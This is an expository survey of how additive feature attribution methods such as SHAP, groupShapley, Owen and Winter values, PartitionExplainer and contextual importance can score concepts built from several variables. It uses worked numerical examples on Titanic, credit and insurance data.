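# Can additive feature attribution be extended to concepts built from several variables?

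## Additive scores, derivatives and intermediate concepts

Additive feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes in variables, such as the age, sex, ticket price and cabin class of a Titanic passenger, and returns a number, such as the probability that the passenger survived. An additive method writes this number as a base value plus one score for each variable. The best-known additive method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Its scores come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players might share what they earn together.

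People often explain a decision using concepts that no single variable represents. They might attribute a Titanic passenger's survival to wealth or family, although the passenger list has no column for either. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, call these intermediate concepts. In their Titanic example, WEALTH combines fare and cabin class, and FAMILY combines the number of siblings and spouses aboard with the number of parents and children aboard. Whether such a concept can have its own score or derivative depends on what scores and derivatives measure for a single variable and on what kind of thing the concept is.

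### The additive model

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the family its definition. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model g that stands in for the original model f near one input x:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Each $z'_i$ is a switch that is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent. The number $\phi_i$ is the score of feature i, $\phi_0$ is the base value, and M is the number of switches. Six earlier methods fit this form. LIME fits a linear model to predictions around x, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a neural network, and the other three build on Shapley values.

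The switches need not match the raw inputs one to one. Lundberg and Lee call them simplified inputs, and a mapping $h_x$ translates each setting of the switches back into a full input for the model. For images, LIME works with patches of pixels called super pixels. A switch at 1 leaves its patch unchanged, a switch at 0 replaces the patch with an average of neighbouring pixels, and one score covers every pixel in the patch. The additive model could therefore handle sets of variables from the start, but its on/off switches cannot represent changes of degree, such as a family having one more member.

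### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, supplies the scores. The features are the players. A value function v assigns to every set S of features a number, the output that the model counts as giving when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

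where N is the set of all M features. The bracket holds the marginal contribution of i, the change in value when i joins the features already in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the features in S come before i. One can thus compute the score by going through every order, noting how much the value changes when i arrives, and taking the average.

The function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ gives a prediction of 6 at the input (2, 3). If a missing variable counts as 0, the function's value is 6 when both variables are known and 0 otherwise. In either order, the first variable added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6. Averaged over the two orders, each variable's score is 3. The two scores sum to the prediction even though the function contains no separate term for either variable.

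Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores in the additive family with three properties. Local accuracy (called efficiency in game theory) requires the base value and the scores to sum exactly to the prediction. Missingness gives a score of zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score in the first model must not be lower. Textbooks usually start from four properties instead: efficiency, symmetry (features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores), the dummy property (a feature that never changes the value gets zero) and additivity (the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores).

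The uniqueness result holds for a given mapping $h_x$. If an analyst uses one binary input to switch two variables on and off together, there is still exactly one set of scores, now for a game with one fewer player. The theorem does not determine which variables to group.

### What counts as missing

Counting a missing variable as 0 was a choice. Most models cannot run with a blank, so every method needs a rule for filling it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three common rules:

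- Fixed baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. The missing variables take their values from one reference input x′.
- Marginal average: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})]$. The missing variables take their values from many reference inputs, usually rows of the data, regardless of what the known variables are.
- Conditional average: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Only cases that agree with x on the known variables count.

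Suppose that the data for the product contain three equally common rows, (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3). The same prediction of 6 then has several explanations:

| Rule | Nothing known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed baseline (1, 2), the means | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Marginal average | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
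| Conditional average | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The conditional average favours $x_1$ because $x_1 = 2$ occurs only with $x_2 = 3$ in these data, so knowing that $x_1 = 2$ is enough to predict 6. The marginal average ignores this dependence and therefore includes the model's output for (2, 0), a pair that never occurs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the variables are independent. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

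Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, then approximate it with the marginal one, which is easier to estimate. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) orders the rules by how much the result depends on the data distribution, from least with a baseline to most with the conditional average. The right rule depends on the purpose. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, separate questions about the model alone from questions about the real behaviour behind it. An explanation of the real behaviour may give a high score to a variable that barely enters the model's formula, because the variable is correlated with one that does. The choice of rule probably matters more for concepts than for single variables, since variables that people group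 under one name, such as fare and cabin class, tend to be correlated.

### Derivatives

A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one variable moves by a very small amount and all the others keep their values:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+t,\dots,x_d) - f(x)}{t}$$

where d is the number of variables. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. For the product, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$ and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2).

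Researchers have used derivatives themselves as explanations. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* explains a classifier's decision at a point by the derivative there of the probability that the true class differs from the predicted one. The aim is to find which features, "or combinations thereof", matter most near a given instance. In the paper's triangular example, both features matter along the hypotenuse and at the corners, while almost only one matters along each of the other two sides. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) describe marginal effects, a common tool in many sciences. These are either derivatives or forward differences, which measure the change in prediction after a step of a chosen size.

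The gradient of the product and its Shapley values both begin with a 3, but these are different quantities. The derivative is a rate: raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by 0.03. The score is an amount of output, half of the 6 units between the prediction and the baseline output. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 2) changes the scores to 2.5 and 1.5 but does not change the gradient. Multiplying each derivative by its variable's distance from the baseline turns the rates into amounts, but with the baseline (0, 0) these are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, which sum to 12, twice the amount to be explained. The sum is too large because each derivative is computed with the other variable at its full value, whereas the Shapley value averages that case with the one where the other variable is at its baseline value.

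For linear functions, multiplying the derivative by the distance from the baseline works. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that three conditions determine this score: linearity, completeness (another name for efficiency) and a score of zero for any variable the function ignores. Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent inputs, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, is the same product with the mean as the baseline. The base value must then be the mean prediction. Their corollary prints the intercept b instead, but b and the scores add up to the prediction only if the weighted means sum to zero. For curved functions, integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from the baseline to x before multiplying, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) explains.

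Even in a linear model, the score can be zero when the derivative is not. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, takes $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5) both inputs equal their means, so both Shapley values should be zero; the software returned 0.007 and −0.021, which is sampling noise. The derivatives are still 0.3 and 0.7. Främling counts the near-zero Shapley values as a failure to produce any explanation. That seems too harsh, since zero correctly describes how this case differs from the average, though it is a poor measure of how much each input could change the output.

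*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) gives the two questions different names. In a linear model, importance is the weight $w_i$, and influence is the signed score relative to a baseline. In a student's weighted average grade, the importance of each course is its credits, and influence enters the calculation only when someone compares the student with a reference group. For non-linear models, Främling replaces the weight with contextual importance, the share of the output's range that a variable or group of variables can cover while the other inputs stay fixed.

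### Three senses of an intermediate concept

"The combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$" can mean at least three things, and the product treats them differently.

The concept can mean the set $\{x_1, x_2\}$, in which case knowing the concept means knowing both numbers. With the baseline (0, 0), the score of the set is 6, because the output goes from 0 to 6 when both variables change from the baseline to (2, 3). However, the set has no single value that can increase. The pair can move in many directions from (2, 3), and no single derivative describes how the output changes in all of them.

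A concept can also be a new quantity computed from the variables by a concept function such as $c = x_1 + x_2$. At (2, 3) this quantity is 5, and we can ask what would happen if it were larger. But c carries less information than the pair. The inputs (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) all have c = 5, but their outputs are 6, 4 and 0. A value function that treats c as known therefore still needs a rule for handling the remaining information. The derivative with respect to c is ambiguous for the same reason. At (2, 3), the output increases at a rate of 3 if c is raised through $x_1$ alone, and at a rate of 2 if it is raised through $x_2$ alone. The derivative depends on the companion variables, which are the quantities that stay fixed while c varies.

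Finally, the concept can be a hidden unit, a number that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. Suppose a network computes $h = x_1 + x_2$ and $k = x_1 - x_2$ and then returns $(h^2 - k^2)/4$, which equals $x_1x_2$. At (2, 3), h is 5 and k is −1. If an experimenter changes h and holds k fixed, the output changes at a rate of h/2 = 2.5. The network's structure determines that k is the companion variable. Another network could compute the same product without any unit equal to $x_1 + x_2$, so there would be no h to change. A result about a hidden unit is therefore specific to one network, even when other networks give the same output for every input.

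FAMILY could be the pair of counts, their sum, or a unit that happens to track how many relatives a passenger has aboard.

### Levels of concepts

Patil and Främling treat a concept as a set of inputs. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, had already defined an intermediate concept as a name for a given set of inputs. The 2023 paper arranges such sets in a levels structure, which is a sequence of partitions of the inputs. The lowest level has each variable on its own, each further level merges sets from the level below, and the top level puts all inputs in one set. In their second example, a data set that rates cars, COMFORT combines three inputs, TECH combines COMFORT with a fourth, and CAR combines TECH with PRICE.

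When sets of variables merge in a linear model, their members' weights add up. Patil and Främling express this as the condition $v(S \cup T) = v(S) + v(T)$ for sets with no member in common, and note that it fails for simple logical functions such as AND. It also fails for the product, where each variable alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 6.

For non-linear models, they base their explanations on contextual importance and do not carry influence scores up through the levels. They argue that scores of opposite sign within a group can cancel and make an important concept look irrelevant. They acknowledge that Shapley values also exist for coalitions and name two approaches that use them, groupShapley and PartitionExplainer. They still see dependence between features as a general difficulty, and they leave levels structures for influence values to future research. That open question concerns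 sets of variables, whereas a score for wealth as a quantity, or a derivative with respect to it, would first need a formula for wealth and a decision about what stays fixed when wealth changes.

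## Shapley values for groups of variables

The Shapley formula needs only a list of players and a value for every coalition, so a player can be a group of variables. An analyst can divide the variables into non-overlapping groups, treat each group as a player, and compute the Shapley values of the resulting game. This gives an intermediate concept an exact score if the concept is defined as a set of variables, such as WEALTH defined as fare and cabin class together.

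### Groups as players

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, use this construction to explain predictions. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be a division of the M variables into G groups. The score of a group B is

$$\phi_B = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{B} \setminus \{B\}} \frac{|R|!\,(G-|R|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{B\}) - v(R)\bigr]$$

where R runs over sets of other groups, |R| is the number of groups in R, and v(R) is the value when all the variables in those groups are known. This is the ordinary formula with groups in place of single features, so efficiency and the other Shapley properties now hold for groups. The value function needs no adjustment, because it already assigns a number to every set of variables.

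Jullum and colleagues tried the method on 10,302 car insurance records with 23 features, which they grouped into personal information, track record and car information. A random forest predicted whether a customer had made a claim. One customer was a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in the past five years. His personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, while his track record and, to some extent, his car raised it. Three scores are easier to read than 23, but they do not show how much of the track record's effect came from his past claims rather than, say, points on his licence.

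Grouping also greatly reduces the computation. Exact Shapley values for $M$ variables require the value of all $2^M$ coalitions. With $G$ groups, the group game uses only the $2^G$ coalitions made of whole groups. For 50 variables in five groups, the number of coalitions falls from about $10^{15}$ to 32.

With many groups, even the smaller game can be too large for an exact calculation. In a second paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas work with data on 22,283 genes from 127 patients. They take 50 published gene sets as groups, and their fitted model uses genes from 23 of them. Since 23 groups form more than eight million coalitions, they use a sample of 5,000.

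An older definition from game theory merges only the group of interest and leaves all other variables as separate players. Its scores do not add up across groups. For example, suppose a model outputs the product of four variables, each equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. When {x₁, x₂} or {x₃, x₄} is merged on its own, it is one of three players and gets 1/3, so the two scores sum to 2/3 although the output is 1. When both groups are players in the same game, each gets 1/2.

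### Group scores and summed scores

A simpler approach is to compute a score for each variable and add the scores within each group. Jullum and colleagues call the result post-grouped Shapley. It can differ from the score the group gets when it is treated as a single player, for example with the function $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0.

The output is 1 when all three variables are known and 0 otherwise. In each of the six possible orders, the last variable contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, so each variable scores 1/3, and the scores of x₁ and x₂ sum to 2/3. If we treat {x₁, x₂} as a single player, only two orders remain, and the group comes last in one of them, so the group and x₃ each score 1/2.

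Harsanyi dividends explain the difference. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. Patil and Främling give the formula

$$\Delta(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

which assumes that the empty coalition has value 0, so one first subtracts the base value from v. For a pair, the dividend is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. The value of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

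$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

When groups become the players, the dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions with members in exactly those groups. The Shapley formula then splits it equally among the groups. If g(T) is the number of groups with at least one member in T, the two scores for a group B are

$$\text{summed: } \sum_{T} \Delta(T)\,\frac{|T \cap B|}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \text{as one player: } \sum_{T:\, T \cap B \neq \emptyset} \frac{\Delta(T)}{g(T)}$$

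Summed scores therefore divide each dividend equally among its variables, while group scores divide it equally among the groups containing those variables. The three-variable product has one non-zero dividend, which belongs to {x₁, x₂, x₃} and equals 1. The group {x₁, x₂} contains two of the three variables and is one of two groups, so its summed score is 2/3 and its group score is 1/2.

The two methods agree on any dividend whose coalition lies inside one group or has the same number of members in each group it touches. For example, both methods split the dividend of a pair that spans two groups equally between those groups. The methods therefore agree on any model whose dividends all belong to single variables or pairs, even if the model contains interactions between groups. They can disagree only if a coalition of at least three variables is spread unevenly over the groups it touches,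 and even then the differences from several coalitions can cancel.

Summing does not always favour the larger group. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a master's thesis (Fulop, 2024), gives an example in which two features, x₁ and x₂, can substitute for each other. Scored separately, x₁, x₂ and x₃ get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the substitutes sum to 1/3, but they get 1/2 as one player. These scores match a game whose value is 1 whenever x₃ is present with at least one of x₁ and x₂. The coalition of all three has a dividend of −1 because the second substitute adds nothing once the first is present. Splitting this dividend equally among the three features takes 2/3 from the pair, whereas splitting it equally between the pair and x₃ takes only 1/2.

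Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its variables' Shapley values if the model is a sum of functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. With a fixed baseline or the marginal average, the first condition is enough, since no dividend then spans two groups. The conditional average requires both. Suppose a model returns x₃, and x₁ and x₂ always equal x₃. Knowing any one of the three is enough to predict the output, so each gets a third of the amount to be explained. Summing therefore gives the group {x₁, x₂} 2/3 of that amount, while treating the group as a single player gives it 1/2, although the model uses neither variable.

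Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to see how far the scores diverge when the conditions fail. They drew ten features from a normal distribution and set all the correlations between features to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. One grouping had groups of four, four and two features, and another had five pairs. The models were either linear or sums of cosines, each with no interactions, interactions within groups, or interactions between groups. The researchers scaled every model's predictions to a standard deviation of 1, then computed the mean absolute difference between summed and group scores for 100 test cases. They present the differences as box plots, without a table of values.

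In the linear models, the difference grew with the correlation. Products of two variables from different groups did not increase it, which fits the rule for pairs. The difference was larger with three groups than with five, and Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups add variance to the summed scores. Unequal group sizes may also contribute. Dividing the ten-variable dividend equally among variables gives a group of four twice as much as a group of two, whereas five pairs get equal shares whether the dividend is divided among variables or groups.

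Another experiment fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was low, the two scores stayed close despite the strong dependence inside groups. Putting dependent variables in the same group therefore makes the choice between summing and grouping matter less.

In the cosine model with interactions between groups, Jullum and colleagues found a large difference between the scores even when all the features were independent. They attribute it to the non-linear interactions, but sampling error is a more likely cause, because every interaction in that model involves just two variables and so the exact scores must be equal. The simulations estimate each expected value from 1,000 random draws, and Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that this produces small differences even where, by their theorem, there should be none.

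### Owen and Winter values

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides a group's score among its members. It averages each variable's marginal contributions over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. For the three-variable product with the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, this excludes the two orders in which x₃ arrives between x₁ and x₂. In the four remaining orders, x₃ comes last twice, and x₁ and x₂ each come last once. The Owen values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

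The Owen values of a group's members always sum to the group's Shapley value when each group is treated as one player. The Owen value splits each coalition's dividend equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's part equally among its members in the coalition. Computing it for one variable requires every combination of the other groups and every subset of the other members of the variable's own group. With 50 variables in five groups of ten, this takes $2^4 \times 2^9 = 8{,}192$ terms, compared with $2^{49}$ for an ordinary Shapley value.

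*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) applies the Owen value to load forecasting. The load on the seven previous days forms one group, which is scored on equal terms with the external features, and the Owen value then divides the group's score among the days. Removing a day's load from the model's input also removes the other features of that day. The paper assumes that these features matter only as context for the load, and that removing them therefore does not affect the Owen values. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to indices like the Owen value, compares scores for single features, scores for whole groups and Owen values on a fraud-detection example. It recommends the Owen value when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence, because group scores alone do not show what each signal contributes.

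In 1989 Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to groups nested inside larger groups. An order now counts only if the members of every group, at every level, arrive together. For the product of four variables, again with every variable at 1 and a baseline of 0, the scores are:

| Structure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₄} (Owen) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
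| The same, with {x₁, x₂} nested inside {x₁, x₂, x₃} (Winter) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The total for {x₁, x₂, x₃} is 1/2 in both grouped versions. Winter proved that a group's total never depends on how the lower levels divide it. Winter values therefore provide influence scores for the levels structures that Patil and Främling describe. In their car example, the total for CAR would divide into scores for TECH and PRICE, and the score for TECH would divide into scores for COMFORT and the one input in TECH that is outside COMFORT. The scores add up at every level, though positive and negative scores inside a concept can cancel.

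### SHAP's PartitionExplainer

The SHAP software library includes PartitionExplainer, a method for nested groups. A binary tree splits the set of variables into two branches, each branch into two more, and so on down to single variables. The two branches at each split share the credit given to the group above them. According to SHAP's documentation, a balanced tree needs a number of model runs roughly equal to the square of the number of variables, while exact Shapley values need exponentially many.

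The documentation describes the results as Owen values. Fulop points out that a tree with several levels produces Winter values, and that Owen values are the special case with one level of groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a notebook on house prices, also calls the results Winter values.

A binary tree cannot treat three equivalent variables equally. For the three-variable product, the two variables that share a branch get 1/4 each and the other gets 1/2. The notebook introduces CoalitionExplainer, which accepts groups with any number of members or subgroups. With all eight variables on one level, its scores matched exact Shapley values, and with a binary tree they matched PartitionExplainer's. The computation at each level grows as $2^K$, where K is the number of branches that meet there. Fulop reports that Winter values closely approximate Shapley values in practice, but the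 three-variable product shows that this is not guaranteed.

According to the documentation, PartitionExplainer accounts for correlations if the tree puts correlated variables together. This is true of a group's total, because the calculation never combines one member's real value with another's replacement value. Splitting the total among the members does use such combinations. The method also combines real and replacement values across groups, even when variables in different groups are correlated.

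When the number of model runs is limited, PartitionExplainer may stop before it reaches single variables. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a page from an older version of the documentation, credit then often stays on an inner branch and is shared by the variables below it. This works well for text and images, where neighbouring words or pixels form natural units, but can be undesirable for tables.

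Recent work on images concentrates on how to build the tree. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds it from the content of each image, because SHAP's built-in hierarchies are inflexible. The paper reports that this method converges faster, because it needs fewer splits on average to locate the relevant region. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that common ways of segmenting an image violate consistency properties. It proposes a segmentation that keeps the meaning of groups aligned across levels, and reports more precise attributions and shorter running times than other SHAP variants on image and tabular data.

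### Choosing the groups

Grouping some variables can change the scores of others. In a product of 50 variables, all at 1 with a baseline of 0, each variable scores 0.02. If an analyst merges 49 of them, the remaining variable scores 0.5, although neither the model nor the input has changed. A group's own score can also depend on how the analyst divides the other variables. In the four-variable product, {x₁, x₂} scores 1/2 when x₃ and x₄ form a group and 1/3 when they are separate players. An analyst could therefore choose groups that make a sensitive variable look more or less influential, so a group score means little without the full list of groups.

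Some groupings are easy to justify. Many models represent a category, such as a job type, by a series of yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1. Scores for the separate columns are of little interest, and Jullum and colleagues suggest treating the columns as one group. They suggest the same for large numbers of features that engineers have computed from a few data sources.

Dependence between variables is another common reason for grouping. When several variables carry nearly the same information, the conditional average spreads their joint contribution over all of them, so each may get a small score. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that these variables may all miss a top-ten list even though the group as a whole belongs on it.

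Aas and colleagues demonstrate this kind of grouping on a model of mortgage default with 28 features, such as the average and maximum daily balance of a customer's accounts. They measure dependence with Kendall's τ, a correlation based on how often two features rank pairs of customers in the same order. The distance between two features is $1 - |\tau|$, so features with a strong negative correlation also count as close. A clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between clusters is the distance between their least similar members. Aas and colleagues use a standard penalty on the number of clusters to choose twelve groups, then sum the individual Shapley values in each.

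Group scores still depended on the value function. For one customer, the twelfth group raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group under the method that models dependence, but lowered it the most under the original Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence. The true scores are unknown for these data, but Aas and colleagues trust the first method more because it was more accurate in their simulations. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies both value functions mathematically, for individual scores and for scores with a coalition structure. It shows that explanations based on the marginal average can become discontinuous, so a very small change in the model can change the explanation a lot.

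In their second paper, Jullum and colleagues prefer groups based on knowledge of the subject, because clusters based on dependence may have no practical meaning. Subject knowledge also seems the better starting point for intermediate concepts, since a group that nobody can name is hard to use in an explanation. However, named groups can still depend strongly on each other, and this is when summed and group scores diverge. Jullum and colleagues also recommend explaining the same prediction several times with different groupings.

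### The argument from financial models

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue that groups are necessary in finance, where several features often describe one characteristic. They use Shapley values with a fixed baseline. They object to summed scores because the sums depend on how a bank records its data and can fall when a borrower's record gets worse.

Suppose a bank records the number of payments less than three months late as x₁ and the number more than three months late as x₂. It could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Chen and colleagues model the probability of default as $\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$, where x₃ is income and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For the input (0, 40, 20) and a baseline of 0, the scores of the two late-payment features sum to about 1/2. If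 the bank uses the alternative records, the same borrower's input is (40, 40, 20) and the sum is 2/3. If the two features are treated as one player, their joint score is 1/2 in both cases.

A strong argument for group scores is that they do not depend on how the information in a group is encoded. A group in the game is either entirely known or entirely missing, so replacing x₁ and x₂ by their sum and difference would not change its score, provided that the baseline is converted as well. However, the division of the score within the group does depend on the encoding. The two late-payment features have Owen values of 0 and 1/2 with the original records, but 1/4 each with the alternative ones. The group score also cannot be used as a score for the total number of late payments alone, because that total carries less information than the pair.

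Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which replacing retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to total assets changes the summed score of the two features from 0.66 to 0.50. This example is less sound because the baseline sets both amounts to 0, which makes the ratio undefined.

The second part of the argument uses the model $\sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3)$, where $x_1$ is the number of late payments, $x_2$ is the amount owed and $x_3$ is an external credit score. When $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4 and the other inputs stay at 2, the sum for $\{x_1, x_2\}$ falls from about 1.33 to 1.17, which Chen and colleagues call absurd. The group score stays at 1.00.

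The fall has a sensible cause, however. At (2, 2, 2), a good credit score can offset either the late payments or the amount owed, but not both. After the increase, it can offset only the amount owed, so its own score shrinks from about −0.33 to −0.17. The prediction is close to 1 in both cases, so the other two scores must sum to less. The group game has no coalition that pairs the credit score with only one of the two features, so the credit score gets zero. Group scores therefore avoid the fall by omitting a real effect of the credit score on the model's predictions.

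If a model's output increases with a variable and the baseline is fixed, raising that variable cannot lower its group's score. Each marginal contribution is the output with the whole group at its current values minus the output with the whole group at the baseline, and raising the variable changes only the first output. The same reasoning holds for the marginal average. It fails for the conditional average, which Jullum and colleagues use, because raising one variable can change the expected values of the missing ones.

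Chen and colleagues also run a test on real credit data, using one borrower with two payments at least 90 days late, two that are 60–89 days late and five that are 30–59 days late. Moving one payment from the 30–59-day category to the 60–89-day category lowers the summed Shapley score for late payments and the sum from integrated gradients, but not the sum of the Owen values. Because this example covers only one borrower, it doesn't show how often the scores fall in this way.

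The disagreements in the constructed examples all come from explaining a probability. Before the logistic function is applied, each model's output is the log odds, which is a sum of separate contributions from the groups. Summed and group scores are identical when they explain the log odds. In the credit score example, both rise from 40 to 60 when the number of late payments increases. Aas and colleagues also consider log odds a more natural scale for adding scores, partly because sums of Shapley values for probabilities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they caution that people find contributions to log odds hard to interpret.

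## Contextual importance as a rival measure for groups

Shapley, Owen and Winter values all measure influence. For concepts such as WEALTH and FAMILY, Patil and Främling prefer contextual importance, which measures how much a group of variables could change the output. They take it from Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which also measures how favourable the group's current values are.

Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, dates the Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) method to a 1992 thesis on decision-support systems. One early application was choosing a waste disposal site in the French region of Rhône-Alpes from more than 3,000 candidates, using 15 criteria (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2019, *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*). People living near the chosen site would want to know the reasons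 for the choice. Standard decision methods give each criterion a fixed weight, its importance, and each value a utility, a number for how desirable that value is. CIU extends both notions to models in which a variable's weight depends on the other variables. For example, Främling notes that the outdoor temperature matters a great deal to a person's comfort outdoors and hardly at all indoors.

### Importance, utility and influence

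To measure a group B at an input x, an analyst varies the variables in B over their allowed ranges and keeps all the others at their values in x. Let $y^{\min}_B$ and $y^{\max}_B$ be the lowest and highest outputs reached in this way, and $y^{\min}$ and $y^{\max}$ the lowest and highest outputs when every variable may change. Contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) are

$$CI(B) = \frac{y^{\max}_B - y^{\min}_B}{y^{\max} - y^{\min}} \qquad\qquad CU(B) = \frac{f(x) - y^{\min}_B}{y^{\max}_B - y^{\min}_B}$$

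Contextual importance and contextual utility both lie between 0 and 1. The utility formula assumes that a higher output is better, so a buyer who wants a low house price would reverse it. When the output is a probability, $y^{\min}$ and $y^{\max}$ are normally 0 and 1, so the importance is the width of the output range that B can cover. To explain a concept by its members, one divides by the concept's output range instead of the full range.

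If both variables in the earlier example, the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), range from 0 to 4, the output ranges from 0 to 16. Varying $x_1$ alone moves the output between 0 and 12, which gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.75 and a utility of 0.5. Varying $x_2$ alone moves it between 0 and 8, which gives $x_2$ an importance of 0.5 and a utility of 0.75. The pair has an importance of 1 and a utility of 0.375.

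CIU also has an influence score, which Främling introduced to allow comparisons with SHAP. With a reference utility $u_0$, usually 0.5, it is

$$\phi_B = CI(B)\,\bigl(CU(B) - u_0\bigr) = \frac{f(x) - \bigl[y^{\min}_B + u_0\,(y^{\max}_B - y^{\min}_B)\bigr]}{y^{\max} - y^{\min}}$$

The right-hand side follows by substitution. If $u_0 = 0.5$, contextual influence is the prediction minus the midpoint of the outputs reachable by varying B, divided by the full range. For the product, it is 0 for $x_1$, 0.125 for $x_2$ and −0.125 for the pair. A group's influence therefore need not equal the sum of its members' influences, and it can have a sign that none of them has.

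CIU requires an allowed range for each variable and a way to find the extreme outputs, but no rule for missing variables. The Python program that Främling describes tries every combination of the categories in the group with every combination of the lowest and highest values of its numerical variables. If this yields fewer inputs than the analyst requested (100 by default), the program adds random ones. It also includes the current input. The result is exact if the output only rises or only falls as each numerical variable increases. Otherwise the sample may miss an extreme, so the estimated range of a group can be too narrow but never too wide. Ten numerical variables already have 1,024 combinations of lowest and highest values, so large groups require many model evaluations.

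### The argument against influence scores

Patil and Främling's case against influence scores for concepts rests on four premises:

1. An influence score compares the present values with a baseline, so it is positive for some variables and negative for others.
2. A concept can contain variables with opposite signs, and their effects then cancel in the concept's score.
3. People take a score near zero to mean that the concept does not matter.
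4. Changing the variables in such a concept could still change the output a lot.

They conclude that a near-zero score for a concept is correct as a measure of influence but misleading as an explanation.

For the function $x_1 - x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the variables' additive scores are 1 and −1, which cancel to give the pair a score of 0. If both variables run from 0 to 1, the contextual importance of each is 0.5 and that of the pair is 1. Treating the pair as one player, as groupShapley does, leaves its score at 0 because the output is the same at (1, 1) as at the baseline. An analyst can reveal the cancellation by showing the members' scores next to the concept's score.

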